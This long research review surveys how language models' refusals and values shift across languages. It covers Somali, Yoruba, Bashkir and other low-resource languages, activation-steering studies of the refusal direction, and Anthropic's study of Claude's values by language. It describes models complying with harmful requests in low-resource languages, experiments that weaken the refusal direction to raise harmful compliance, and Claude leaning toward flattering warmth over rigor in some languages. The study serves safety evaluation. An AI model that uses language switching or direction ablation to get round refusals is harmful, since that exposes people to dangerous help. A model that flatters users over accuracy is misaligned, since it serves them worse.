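The largest gaps come from small models in languages they can barely use. Dahir, an independent researcher, tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. The requests came from two public English test sets, and Dahir, a native Somali speaker, verified the translations. Every model received the same English instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, and answered each request once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the replies into refused, complied and unclear. The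 unclear replies, which were incoherent, off-topic or in an unrelated language, correspond closely to non-engagement.

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Gap in points (95% interval) | Complied in English | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 7% | 93 (88 to 98) | 0% | 12% | 81% |
| Aya-23-8B | 83% | 5% | 78 (68 to 87) | 17% | 4% | 91% |
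| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 25% | 71 (61 to 80) | 4% | 4% | 71% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 60% | 40 (31 to 50) | 0% | 10% | 30% |

Chance cannot explain gaps this large. Llama refused 93 of the requests only in English and none only in Somali. If language made no difference, each of those 93 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a result this lopsided would be

p = 2 × (1/2)⁹³ ≈ 2 × 10⁻²⁸

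Even for Gemma, with 40 requests refused only in English and none only in Somali, the same calculation gives about 2 in a trillion.

Harmful compliance changed far less than refusal did. Across the four models, it rose from 21 of 400 replies in English to 30 of 400 in Somali, and only nine of those 30 were in coherent Somali, all from Gemma. Aya complied less often in Somali than in English. When their Somali replies were clear, Gemma and Qwen still usually refused (60 of 70 and 25 of 29). Llama refused in only 7 of 19 clear replies, which looks more like a real loss of refusal, though 19 replies are too few to say much.

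Dahir also gave the models 50 harmless requests in Somali and rated the answers by hand. Gemma's answers were helpful 32% of the time, and the other three models' answers 2% of the time or less. Most of the missing refusals therefore came from models that could hardly function in Somali. Aya's developers don't list Somali among its 23 supported languages. Aya refused 34% of the harmless requests but only 5% of the harmful ones, so its refusals are poor evidence that it detected harm. Qwen gave no on-topic answers to the harmless requests, yet refused 25% of the harmful ones and 12% of the harmless ones. It may have processed enough of a request to detect danger without being able to write an answer.

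Tokenization offers a partial explanation. The models' tokenizers split Somali words into 2.2 to 2.5 pieces on average, compared with about 1.1 for English. Gemma's tokenizer splits Somali words least, and Gemma refused most often in Somali. But Aya's tokenizer splits them second least, and Aya refused least often.

Several features of the study could make the gap look larger than it is. Both test sets are public, so the models may have seen the English requests during training, but they almost certainly never saw the Somali versions. Three of the four models ran in a compressed form that may damage Somali more than English. Dahir also wrote the translations, checked the judge and labeled the 34 replies that the judge did not classify. The judge agreed with Dahir on all 74 replies in a spot check, but most of these were formulaic refusals or obvious gibberish, which are easy to classify.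 These problems could affect the exact figures but could not plausibly explain a gap of 93 points.

### A commercial model in West African languages

A large gap in a commercial model would be more worrying, because such models usually understand more. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) reports such a gap in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In January 2026 the model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with around two million speakers. The order roughly follows how much text exists online in each language.

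This comparison is much weaker than the Somali one. There were only 14 requests per language, so a single reply changes a rate by seven percentage points. The requests also differed in framing. The English ones were blunt, while the others placed the same kind of harm in role play, folklore or historical research. Faruna chose this deliberately to test whether the model responds to intent or to surface wording, and concludes that language is the dominant factor, but the design can't separate language from framing. Akinode and colleagues found that adapting requests to African settings can raise harmful compliance sharply even in English.

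The measured drop could also include refusals that the scoring software missed. Faruna counted a reply as a refusal if it contained an English phrase such as "I cannot" or had fewer than 20 words. As Faruna acknowledges, a longer refusal written in Yoruba would count as compliance. A longer irrelevant reply would too.

Faruna also proposes a measure called Refusal Centroid Drift (RCD), the share of English refusals that disappear in language L:

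RCD(L) = 1 − R_L / R_EN

where R_L and R_EN are the refusal rates in L and in English. The published values do not follow this formula. For Igala, 1 − 35/90 is 0.61, but Faruna gives 0.55, which is the simple difference between 90% and 35%. The values for the other three languages are also simple differences. And despite its name, the measure uses only refusal rates, so it provides no evidence of any movement inside the model.

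Better-controlled work still provides evidence of a gap in commercial models. The four models that Nawal and colleagues tested fetched harmful web pages much more often when the same requests were in Igbo. The direction of Faruna's result is plausible, but the size is very uncertain.

### Why small and large gaps are compatible

A near-zero gap for Claude in Korean and a 93-point gap for Llama in Somali may seem to contradict each other. They differ in both the model and the language, however, and a simple calculation shows that even an identical tendency to refuse could produce both. Let u be the share of harmful requests that a model understands well enough to respond to, r its refusal rate on those requests and s its refusal rate on the rest. Its overall refusal rate is then

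R = u·r + (1 − u)·s

Suppose r is 98% and s is 5% for every model and language. In English, where u is close to 100%, each model refuses 98% of harmful requests. A frontier model that understands 99% of them in Korean refuses about 97%. A small model that understands 5% of them in Somali refuses about 10%. The gap from English is one point for the frontier model and 88 points for the small one, although both refuse the same share of the requests they understand.

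The real models probably don't behave this simply. Llama's 12 harmful and 7 refused replies suggest that r may fall in a language the model knows poorly, and the Igbo results suggest that something similar can happen in commercial models. The calculation only shows that comparing the two gaps can't tell us whether r has changed. To find out, researchers would need to measure understanding and refusal together, in the same model and language.

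The most informative test is a strong model in a low-resource language it understands well, such as Fable 5.2 in Yoruba. If Fable 5.2 refused far less often in Yoruba than in English, poor comprehension would be a much less convincing explanation. A small gap would extend the reassuring results beyond the languages that developers have the strongest commercial reasons to get right.

### Why released models cannot show transfer from English

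Anthropic does not disclose enough about its training data to show whether its models learned to refuse from English examples alone. It says Opus 4.6's training data included material from paid contractors, data generated inside the company and data from Claude users who opted in, but it does not list the languages for either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5.1. Both models may therefore have learned to refuse in Korean from Korean examples.

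Models can reach similar final scores through direct training or transfer. In the RefusEU experiment, the 70B model's harmful compliance rate was almost the same in German after English-only training as in Slovenian after training on all 12 languages. It is impossible to tell from these two rates alone that the German result came from transfer while the Slovenian result needed multilingual data.

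A released product's safety results depend on more than the model's training. The claude.ai system prompt raised Fable 5.1's harmless response rate by almost five points with no additional training, and production safeguards can block requests that the model itself would have answered. These measures protect users, but they make it harder to attribute a good result to what the model learned. Developers could make their models far more useful as evidence by naming the languages that had no alignment data and publishing refusal, harmful compliance and comprehension rates for each.

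## Looking for the refusal signal inside the model

When a model answers a harmful request in Yoruba after refusing the same request in English, its reply rarely shows why. To refuse properly, the model has to understand the request, recognize that it is harmful, refuse as a result, and write a refusal that the user can read. Researchers can check these steps separately in open-weight models because they can record the models' internal states.

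At every layer, a model represents each token of a prompt as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers usually study the vector at the end of the prompt, which can draw on the whole request. They can train a classifier on it, as Zhang and colleagues did to detect harm. They can also change the vector and see whether the reply changes, which is the only way to show that the model uses the information in it.

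| Step | Evidence that it works | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request | Translations of the same sentence produce similar states | Translations look no more alike than unrelated sentences |
| Recognizing harm | A classifier separates harmful from harmless requests | The classifier does no better than chance |
| Triggering refusal | Harmful requests move the state to where the model refuses | The classifier works, but the model's state stays where it complies |
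| Writing the refusal | The user gets a readable refusal | The state matches that of a refused request, but the reply is harmful or garbled |

An early failure can hide whether the later steps work. If a model can't understand a request, its internal state won't mark the request as harmful, whatever its safety training taught it.

### Concepts shared between languages

A refusal learned in English can only appear in Korean if the two languages share something inside the model. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) looked for shared concepts by copying internal states from one prompt into another (activation patching). They gave Llama 2 7B one prompt to translate the word for "book" from German into Italian, and another to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They then copied the state at the end of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a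 time. Copying at early layers changed nothing, and the model still wrote "lemon" in Chinese. Copying at layers 12 to 16 made it write "lemon" in Italian, and copying at later layers made it write "book" in Italian. The output language and the concept therefore entered the model's state at different layers, and one could change without the other.

Dumas and colleagues then averaged the states for one concept over several pairs of languages, and the model translated better with the average than without it. If the model kept a separate concept of a book for each language, the average should have been a useless mixture. The team saw the same pattern in other models, including one with 70 billion parameters.

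Shared concepts form early in pretraining, but languages don't benefit from them equally. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein et al., 2026) applied the same method to 26 saved stages of EuroLLM-1.7B. How well a language connected to the shared concepts depended on how much of the training data was in that language. The model largely failed to translate words to or from Welsh and Swahili, which were missing from the data, but did fairly well with Cantonese, which was also missing but resembles Mandarin. When Körner and colleagues read the translations, they found that some apparent improvements were only changes in behavior, such as choosing a different sense of an ambiguous word. Their test covered only nouns, and recognizing a skirt or a mill is much simpler than recognizing a request for help with fraud.

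The connection to English also predicts whether a model answers a particular question correctly. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can you map it to English?*, used multiple-choice questions that exist in parallel translations. In their example, the statement "I am a cat" can continue with "Meow" or "Woof", and the French version offers the same choice. Let e₁ and e₂ be the model's states for the two English versions, f₁ and f₂ its states for the matching French ones, and S their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way. The question counts as aligned if

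S(e₁, f₁) and S(e₂, f₂) are both greater than S(e₁, f₂) and S(e₂, f₁)

Questions that a model got right in English but wrong in another language were aligned less often in the middle layers than questions it got right in both. Because a model can pass this test by luck when there are only two options, the team also used stricter versions.

To test whether poor alignment caused the errors, Ravisankar and colleagues copied the model's internal state from the English version of a question into the model as it processed the same question in another language. This often corrected the answer. A state from an unrelated English question with the same answer letter worked less well, so the question's meaning helped, not just the letter. They tested only one model, Llama 3.1 8B, in languages it officially supports. The questions were unrelated to safety, but the results show that an error in another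 language can occur because the model fails to reach a representation it already has for English.

### The refusal direction

The refusal direction is the average difference between a model's internal states on harmful and on harmless requests. If h(x) is the state for request x at a chosen layer and token, the direction for language L is

r_L = mean of h(x) over harmful requests in L − mean of h(x) over harmless requests in L

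Averaging cancels most of what is peculiar to single requests. To compare the directions for two languages, researchers use their cosine,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, machine-translated English requests into 13 other languages and found that the refusal directions were nearly parallel across languages. Strengthening the English direction reduced Gemma-2-9B's compliance with harmful requests to 0% in most languages, and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Weakening it raised compliance in every language. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well as the English one.

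This is strong evidence against explanation A, that refusal is a pattern tied to English wording. A direction computed from Thai requests would be unlikely to control refusals in German if the model were reacting to English phrases. The result doesn't help us choose between a simple rule (B) and an abstract disposition (C), because a model needs some signal to start a refusal whether it has applied a rule or weighed the consequences.

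The experiment also shows more about how refusal works than about how often it happens. Before computing a direction, the team discarded harmful requests if the model had less than a 50% chance of starting its response with the usual opening words of a refusal. The directions therefore describe the model's state when it is inclined to refuse. Strengthening the direction doesn't make a model better at recognizing harm. Arditi and colleagues, who described the direction for English in 2024, found that adding it also made models refuse harmless requests.

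If the direction is shared, something else has to explain why refusals fail more often in some languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which for each request is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance from its state to others in its own group and b is the average distance to states in the other group. A score near 1 means that the groups are compact and far apart. The table compares average scores with harmful compliance, for which the team counted replies that an automatic classifier did not label as refusals.

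| Language | Llama-3.1-8B: separation | Compliance | Qwen2.5-7B: separation | Compliance | Gemma-2-9B: separation | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% | 0.39 | 9.6% | 0.31 | 0.4% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% | 0.24 | 13.5% | 0.29 | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% | 0.20 | 14.9% | 0.28 | 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% | 0.21 | 21.0% | 0.28 | 4.5% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% | 0.29 | 74.0% | 0.23 | 56.6% |

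English has the best separation in all three models, but the other languages don't fit the explanation well. In Llama and Qwen, Yoruba has the best separation outside English and by far the highest compliance. Wang and colleagues say Yoruba scores well because its harmful requests lie close together, even though they aren't far from the harmless ones. If so, the score mixes closeness within a group with distance between groups, and is a poor guide to whether a model recognizes harm. The positions of individual requests support the explanation better, since the harmful requests that the models answered lay between the harmless ones and the harmful ones they refused.

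### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) points out that Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. Ivanova repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik. Without intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Ivanova then strengthened the English refusal direction.

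| Language | Compliance before | Compliance after | Share of compliance removed | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 0.24 | 0.01 | 96% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 0.88 | 0.41 | 53% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 0.92 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.065 |

The English direction nearly eliminated compliance in Belarusian but only about halved it in Bashkir and Tajik. It still changed the outcome for almost half of all requests in those two languages, so the model can refuse in them when something triggers the refusal. Separation was also much worse in Bashkir and Tajik than in English (0.356).

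Ivanova concludes that directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik requests don't reliably control refusal in any language. The figures support this better for Bashkir than for Tajik. Weakening the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%. Weakening the Bashkir direction raised it only to 44% and hardly changed compliance in English.

Measuring at only one layer can also miss a signal that exists at another. At the layer Ivanova used for English, the Bashkir direction was nearly perpendicular to the English one, with a cosine of about −0.01. The two were more similar at later layers, while the Tajik direction was closest to the English one at earlier layers.

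Differences in how well the model understands these languages may explain much of the gap between them. Ivanova counts every reply that isn't a refusal as compliance, so the 92% for Tajik could include irrelevant or incoherent replies. No native speakers reviewed the machine translations. Ivanova checked them using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, which helps least with Bashkir.

### Overlap with English in four African languages

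Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found far less overlap than Wang and colleagues did. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful requests and also wrote versions adapted to local culture. For each language L, the team computed how much of the English refusal direction remained:

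retained component = 100 × (r_EN · r_L) / (r_EN · r_EN)

This equals 100 × cos(r_EN, r_L) × |r_L| / |r_EN|, so it depends on both the angle between the vectors and their relative length. The largest value for literal translations was for Swahili in Llama, with a cosine of 0.4626 and a retained component of 27.3%. The relative length is therefore

|r_L| / |r_EN| = 0.273 / 0.4626 ≈ 0.59

The Swahili vector is about 0.59 times as long as the English one and points about 62 degrees away from it. Even if the two were parallel, the Swahili vector's component along the English direction would be only 59% of the English vector's length.

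For the other 11 combinations of language and model in the main results, the retained component ranged from −7.4% to 8.6%. The same calculation gives relative lengths between about 0.28 and 0.60 for all 12 combinations, so the near-zero values come mainly from the angle. In these models, the average difference between harmful and harmless requests in Hausa or Amharic is close to perpendicular to the corresponding difference in English. A culturally adapted prompt made little difference, raising the retained component for Swahili in Llama from 27.3% to 27.7%.

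Differences in method may explain part of the conflict with Wang's results. Oppong and colleagues took their main figures from layer 16 in every model, whereas Wang and colleagues searched for the layer and token where the direction had the most influence on refusal. Wang's team also used only harmful requests that the model was inclined to refuse. If a model rarely refuses in Hausa, an average over all harmful Hausa requests mostly reflects requests it would have answered.

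### Missing safety or missing comprehension

A near-zero overlap could mean that a model understands harmful requests in Hausa without connecting them to refusal, or that it doesn't understand them. Oppong and colleagues favor the first explanation. They cite the cosine of 0.95 to 0.996 between the vectors for literal and culturally adapted requests as a sign that the models encode the meaning. But they computed both vectors by subtracting the same average for harmless requests in the same language, and both sets of requests cover the same topics, so the vectors could easily be similar even if the models understood little.

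Native speakers who read the models' replies reported many signs that the models had not understood the prompts. Replies in Twi repeated the prompt or, in one model, drifted into Bible verses. Qwen2.5 answered some Twi prompts in French, Wolof or Yoruba, and its Amharic script was often corrupted. The team acknowledges that the models' tokenizers break Amharic into so many pieces that this probably distorts the measurements before safety plays any part. One example does support the team's explanation. Mistral answered a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so it clearly understood the request. The team did not apply the measure to a language such as German, in which similar models refuse reliably. A low score there would have suggested a problem with the measure, and a high one would have made the results for the African languages more convincing.

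*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* provides stronger evidence that models can recognize harmful requests even when they fail to refuse them. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87.9% in ten high-resource languages to 43.9% in six low-resource ones. The team computed a direction from the high-resource languages only and scored each request by how far the model's internal state lay along that direction. They then measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including several in which the models seldom refused.

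AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high even if every harmful request scores below the threshold for refusal. Suppose a model refuses when the score passes 6, and harmful requests average 10 in English and 4 in Khmer, while harmless ones average 0 in both. The harmful Khmer requests would still be distinguishable from the harmless ones, but the model would answer most of them. The measured scores shifted in this way, and strengthening the direction restored many refusals.

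The team then used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language to adjust a classifier. They strengthened the direction for requests the classifier labeled harmful and weakened it for those labeled harmless. The average gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests widened from 34 points to 54.5. In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were requests that the classifier had mislabeled as harmless. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labeled 68% of them as harmful, but the model answered anyway. So the main remaining problem was recognizing harmful requests in Gemma and getting from recognition to refusal in Qwen.

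This study's results also suggest that Qwen understood Amharic poorly. It originally refused 4.4% of harmful requests in that language and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals did not depend on whether a request was harmful.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that the harmless requests in such tests are too easy to distinguish from harmful ones, because a classifier can tell a request for a bomb recipe from a request for a cake recipe by its topic. They trained classifiers on English and tested them in nine other languages, first with unrelated harmless requests and then with XSTest, whose harmless requests are worded like harmful ones. The table gives AUC for seven of the languages.

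| Language | Qwen2.5-7B: unrelated requests | Qwen2.5-7B: similar wording | Aya-Expanse-8B: similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

The classifiers did almost as well in French as in English but little better than chance in Amharic. To check whether poor machine translation was to blame, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. Telugu and Vietnamese scored about the same (68.6 and 67.6 on a 100-point scale), but the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and only 0.02 in Vietnamese. But this check measures overall similarity, and the harmfulness of an XSTest prompt can depend on a single word, which a translation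 can get wrong even when the rest is right. The number of pieces the tokenizer splits each word into also explained about half of the difference between resource levels, although with nine languages the analysis could not separate the two influences.

The two studies are compatible. The high-resource direction separates plainly harmful requests from unrelated harmless ones in Amharic, and a model that used this signal would refuse more of the harmful ones. But the signal may reflect only a dangerous topic, because the separation almost disappears when the harmless requests also sound dangerous. That is closer to a failure of comprehension than a failure of safety, and it fits the results of the comprehension test by Nawal and colleagues, in which small models usually could not state the goal of a harmful request in a low-resource language.

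### Between recognizing harm and refusing

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, describe the refusal mechanism in low-resource languages as "intact but untriggered". They translated 385 harmful requests into 17 languages, along with harmless versions of similar structure and length, and studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They treat refusal as a threshold, so that a model refuses when

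r̂ · h(x) > τ

where r̂ is an English refusal direction scaled to length 1. Their direction compares requests that the model refused with requests that it answered, so it is closer to the decision to refuse than the difference between harmful and harmless requests is.

In languages such as Turkish, Indonesian and Hindi, classifiers trained on each language separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of at least 0.85, even in conditions where the models often complied. Ifebi and colleagues infer that the models represent the harm, but that the signal falls below the threshold for refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers' performance fell toward chance in the later layers, so the phrase "intact but untriggered" fits the middle group of languages better than the lowest group. The team found no cases in which the refusal mechanism failed after receiving a strong enough harm signal.

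That conclusion depends partly on a threshold of 0.95 that the team chose. The classifiers may also have had an easy task, because the harmless versions replace violent wording with peaceful wording, and a model could tell harmful from harmless by vocabulary. Ifebi and colleagues also report that the classifiers' directions were 40 to 65 degrees away from the English one even in high-resource languages, and close to 90 degrees away in the lowest group. These angles probably exaggerate the differences, because with 770 prompts and several thousand dimensions, very different classifiers can separate the same data equally well. Even two classifiers for English might point in different directions.

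Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, give a clearer picture of what happens after recognition. They studied Sarvam-30B, a larger Indian reasoning model built for the languages in question, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In its middle layers, the average difference between harmful and harmless requests pointed in nearly the same direction in English and the Indian languages, with a cosine of about 0.90. The English vector was longer, at 37.4 compared with 22 to 25. By Oppong and colleagues' formula, the Indian languages therefore retain 53% to 60% of the English direction, about twice as much as in the best African case.

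The change in the model's state during a refusal was almost perpendicular to this harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10, and was largest in the last layers. Strengthening the harm direction could still cause refusals. Doing so once had no effect on the output, but doing so at every step of the reply turned 65% of the harmful answers into refusals, while causing refusals for only 4% of harmless requests. A random direction of the same size turned only about 13% of the harmful answers into refusals. The model therefore seems to reach a refusal gradually as it writes, rather than in a single step after reading the request.

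The step from recognition to refusal also depends more on language. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small networks called experts. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use was most closely related to harm. In the middle layers, 43% of the experts on either the English list or an Indian language's list were on both, but in the last layer this fell to 3%. They found the same pattern in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English. They suggest that using different experts may allow refusal to fail in one language and work in another, but they did not test this by changing which experts the model used.

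Sarvam-30B detects harm in Hindi in much the same way as in English, and its refusals fail at a later step. Qwen2.5-7B seems to fail at the first step in Amharic, because it barely understands the request. Whether safety or comprehension is missing therefore depends on how well the model handles the language.

### Safety features tied to a language

Information about safety can also be mixed with information about which language the model is using. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (*When Safety Speaks a Language*, 2026) examined this in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break an internal state into features that each add a fixed direction to the state. There are many features, but only a few are active at once. For each of eight languages, at every layer, they picked the five features that best predicted a harmful reply and the five that best identified the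 language. To measure entanglement, they took each harm feature's highest cosine similarity with any of the language features and averaged the results.

In the last third of the layers, where the safety signals were strongest, entanglement averaged 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen but only about 0.1 in Gemma. This difference mattered when the team switched off harm features in Hindi. All three models gave fewer harmful replies, but Llama and Qwen also wrote less of their replies in Hindi, while Gemma's replies stayed in Hindi. Entanglement at the layers the team changed was 0.52 in Llama, 0.54 in Qwen and 0.04 in Gemma.

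In another experiment, the team switched off Vietnamese features associated with harmless replies and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. The share of Qwen's output in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points, compared with 5 in Gemma and less than 1 in Llama. The Vietnamese and Chinese harm features were very similar in Qwen (0.81), much less similar in Gemma (0.22) and barely similar in Llama (0.03).

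Upadhyaya and Sikdar conclude that entanglement predicts how much a safety intervention will damage a model's language. Their results support a broad difference between models, but they cover too few interventions to establish a precise relationship. After the Hindi intervention, for example, 79% of Qwen's replies were fully fluent, compared with 76% of Llama's, although Qwen's entanglement was slightly higher.

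English had the least in common with the other languages in all three models. This result and the finding that the English refusal direction works almost everywhere can both hold, because the two studies measure different things. Wang and colleagues averaged over all the differences between harmful and harmless requests, while Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared five features at a time, chosen by how well they predicted the model's replies. A direction can control refusal in many languages even if the features that most strongly predict harmful replies differ from one language to another. The shared direction shows a common mechanism, but not that every part of safety behavior is independent of language. The earlier finding that the same neurons promote toxic text in many languages has the same limitation.

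### Which models and languages the evidence covers

Most of these safety studies used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest model had 30 billion. Several tested the same few models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so their agreement is weaker evidence about other models. The studies also relied heavily on machine-translated lists of blunt English requests. No study covered more than 23 languages, and the models could barely write many of the low-resource ones.

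The evidence also differs in strength. Wang and colleagues, Ivanova, and Kompella and Mahajan changed internal states and observed the effect on replies. Oppong and colleagues only measured angles and lengths, and they describe their evidence as correlational. A model's poor grasp of Hausa may produce both a low cosine and a high compliance rate in that language, without either causing the other.

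Claude Fable 5.2 loses little even in Yoruba, so closed frontier models might behave more like Sarvam-30B in Hindi than like a small model in Amharic. Outside researchers can't check this because they don't have access to those models' internal states.

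## Testing values and character as well as refusals

Most tests of language shift measure refusal, whether they examine replies or internal states. Refusal is convenient to study because developers deliberately train models to refuse requests that are fairly easy to recognize, and refusals usually begin with one of a few stock phrases. But it is a narrow test, because most conversations never call for a refusal, and a model that refuses correctly in every language could still flatter its users in some of them.

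An abstract disposition (explanation C) should affect ordinary conversations as well as refusals. If a user asks for feedback on a business plan in any language the model understands, the model should point out a serious flaw, admit what it doesn't know and weigh the user's hopes against the risks. A simple rule that attaches "refuse" to the concept of burglary (explanation B) would not affect this feedback. Tests of advice and honesty can therefore help distinguish B from C, which refusal tests mostly cannot do.

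Values and character are difficult to test across languages because good advice has no single correct form. A model should refuse to help with a burglary in every language, but how bluntly it should criticize a plan depends partly on what the listener expects. In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) ask whether a multilingual model answers questions about values like a polyglot, with the same views in every language, or like a multitude of monolingual models with different views. Even a polyglot changes tone between languages, so a test has to distinguish changes in tone from changes in views.

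### Values in 309,815 conversations

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) studies real conversations instead of test questions. It builds on *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), which identified 3,307 values in the responses of earlier Claude models. Here, a value is any normative consideration, such as transparency, that a response states or demonstrates, whether or not Claude itself holds it.

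The team grouped the 3,307 values by hand into 339 broader ones. They then sampled 309,815 conversations in which a user had given Claude a subjective task, with about 5,000 for each pairing of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) with the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. For every conversation, Claude labeled each of the 339 values as present or absent. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed, and the team controlled for all three statistically. Without these controls, Claude would seem warmer in a language whose users often ask for emotional support, even if the language itself had no effect on its behavior.

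Finally, the team looked for values that tend to occur together and reduced the labels to four axes. Encouragement, for example, often occurs with positive framing and less often with accuracy, so encouragement and accuracy lie toward opposite ends of one axis. Each axis depends mainly on a small set of the 339 values. The last column of the table lists the languages furthest toward each end of each axis.

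| Axis | Typical values at the first end | Typical values at the second end | Languages furthest toward each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference–caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic; English |
| Warmth–rigor | Encouragement, positive framing | Accuracy, transparency | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth–brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance | English; Arabic |
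| Candor–execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results orientation, optimization | Dutch; Indonesian |

Claude's responses differed most between languages on the warmth–rigor and candor–execution axes. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more humor and polite language and affirmed users' ideas more often. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Its English and Arabic responses leaned in opposite directions on all four axes.

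For the models, Anthropic gives the differences in standard deviations (σ) across all conversations. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.17σ toward warmth and 0.14σ toward deference, while Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24σ toward caution and 0.23σ toward depth. On deference–caution, the two models are therefore 0.38σ apart. If positions on the axis follow a bell curve, the probability that a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation is more deferential than a random Opus 4.7 one is

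Φ(0.38 / √2) ≈ 0.61

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 0.5 would mean no difference. Anthropic describes the differences between models as small compared with the variation between conversations, but structured and detectable.

### What the language differences could mean

Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences between languages. It suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data. The kind of text may also matter, since one language's data could include more professional writing than another's. Claude may also be following each language's conversational norms, in which case some of the variation may be welcome, though Anthropic isn't sure how much. The company's constitution for Claude, which describes the values and character it wants the models to have, doesn't specify how warmth, caution or honesty should vary across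 languages. Anthropic says deciding this would mean weighing the views of the people who speak each language.

The labels behind these measurements came from Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. Anthropic reviewed the method manually and tested it on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out some remaining language bias. Hindi, for instance, builds respect into its pronouns and verb forms, and a labeler might count this ordinary politeness as warmth.

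People who write to Claude in Hindi may also be younger than those who write in English, or may ask for feedback earlier in a project, and labels for task and topic would capture these differences only roughly. The study compares similar requests, whereas most tests of language shift compare translations of the same request.

Even a perfectly measured shift toward warmth would be ambiguous, because a position on the axis reflects the balance between two groups of values. If Claude's feedback in Hindi contains every correction in the English feedback plus more encouragement, it will sit closer to the warm end. Feedback that replaces the corrections with praise will too, but it serves the user much worse. This second possibility is a real concern because Claude did tend to be less rigorous in conversations where it was warmer. Candor and execution, however, are not true opposites and could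 appear in the same conversation, as The Decoder notes, so Claude's lean toward execution in Indonesian doesn't show that it was less honest there.

The four axes also capture only about 15% of the variation that remained after the controls, so Claude's answers could differ between languages in ways the axes miss. Still, the study shows that character varies measurably with language in models whose refusals are very consistent across languages. Opus 4.6, one of the three models, scored nearly the same on harmful requests in all seven languages of Anthropic's safety tests.

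### Asking the same question in several languages

Experiments with translated questions avoid the problem of different users. Piper (2025), in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, wrote 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes to family, religion and politics. Some came directly from the survey, while others asked for personal advice. Human translators put them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Piper then asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each question three times in each language, including English.

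The models' answers were mostly very similar across languages, and more consistent than people's answers are across countries. In all six languages, the models strongly disagreed that a son's education should come before a daughter's. When a user said that her husband had hit her, they told her it wasn't her fault and recommended support organizations. In every language, GPT-4o advised a parent who disapproved of their son being gay to listen without judgment.

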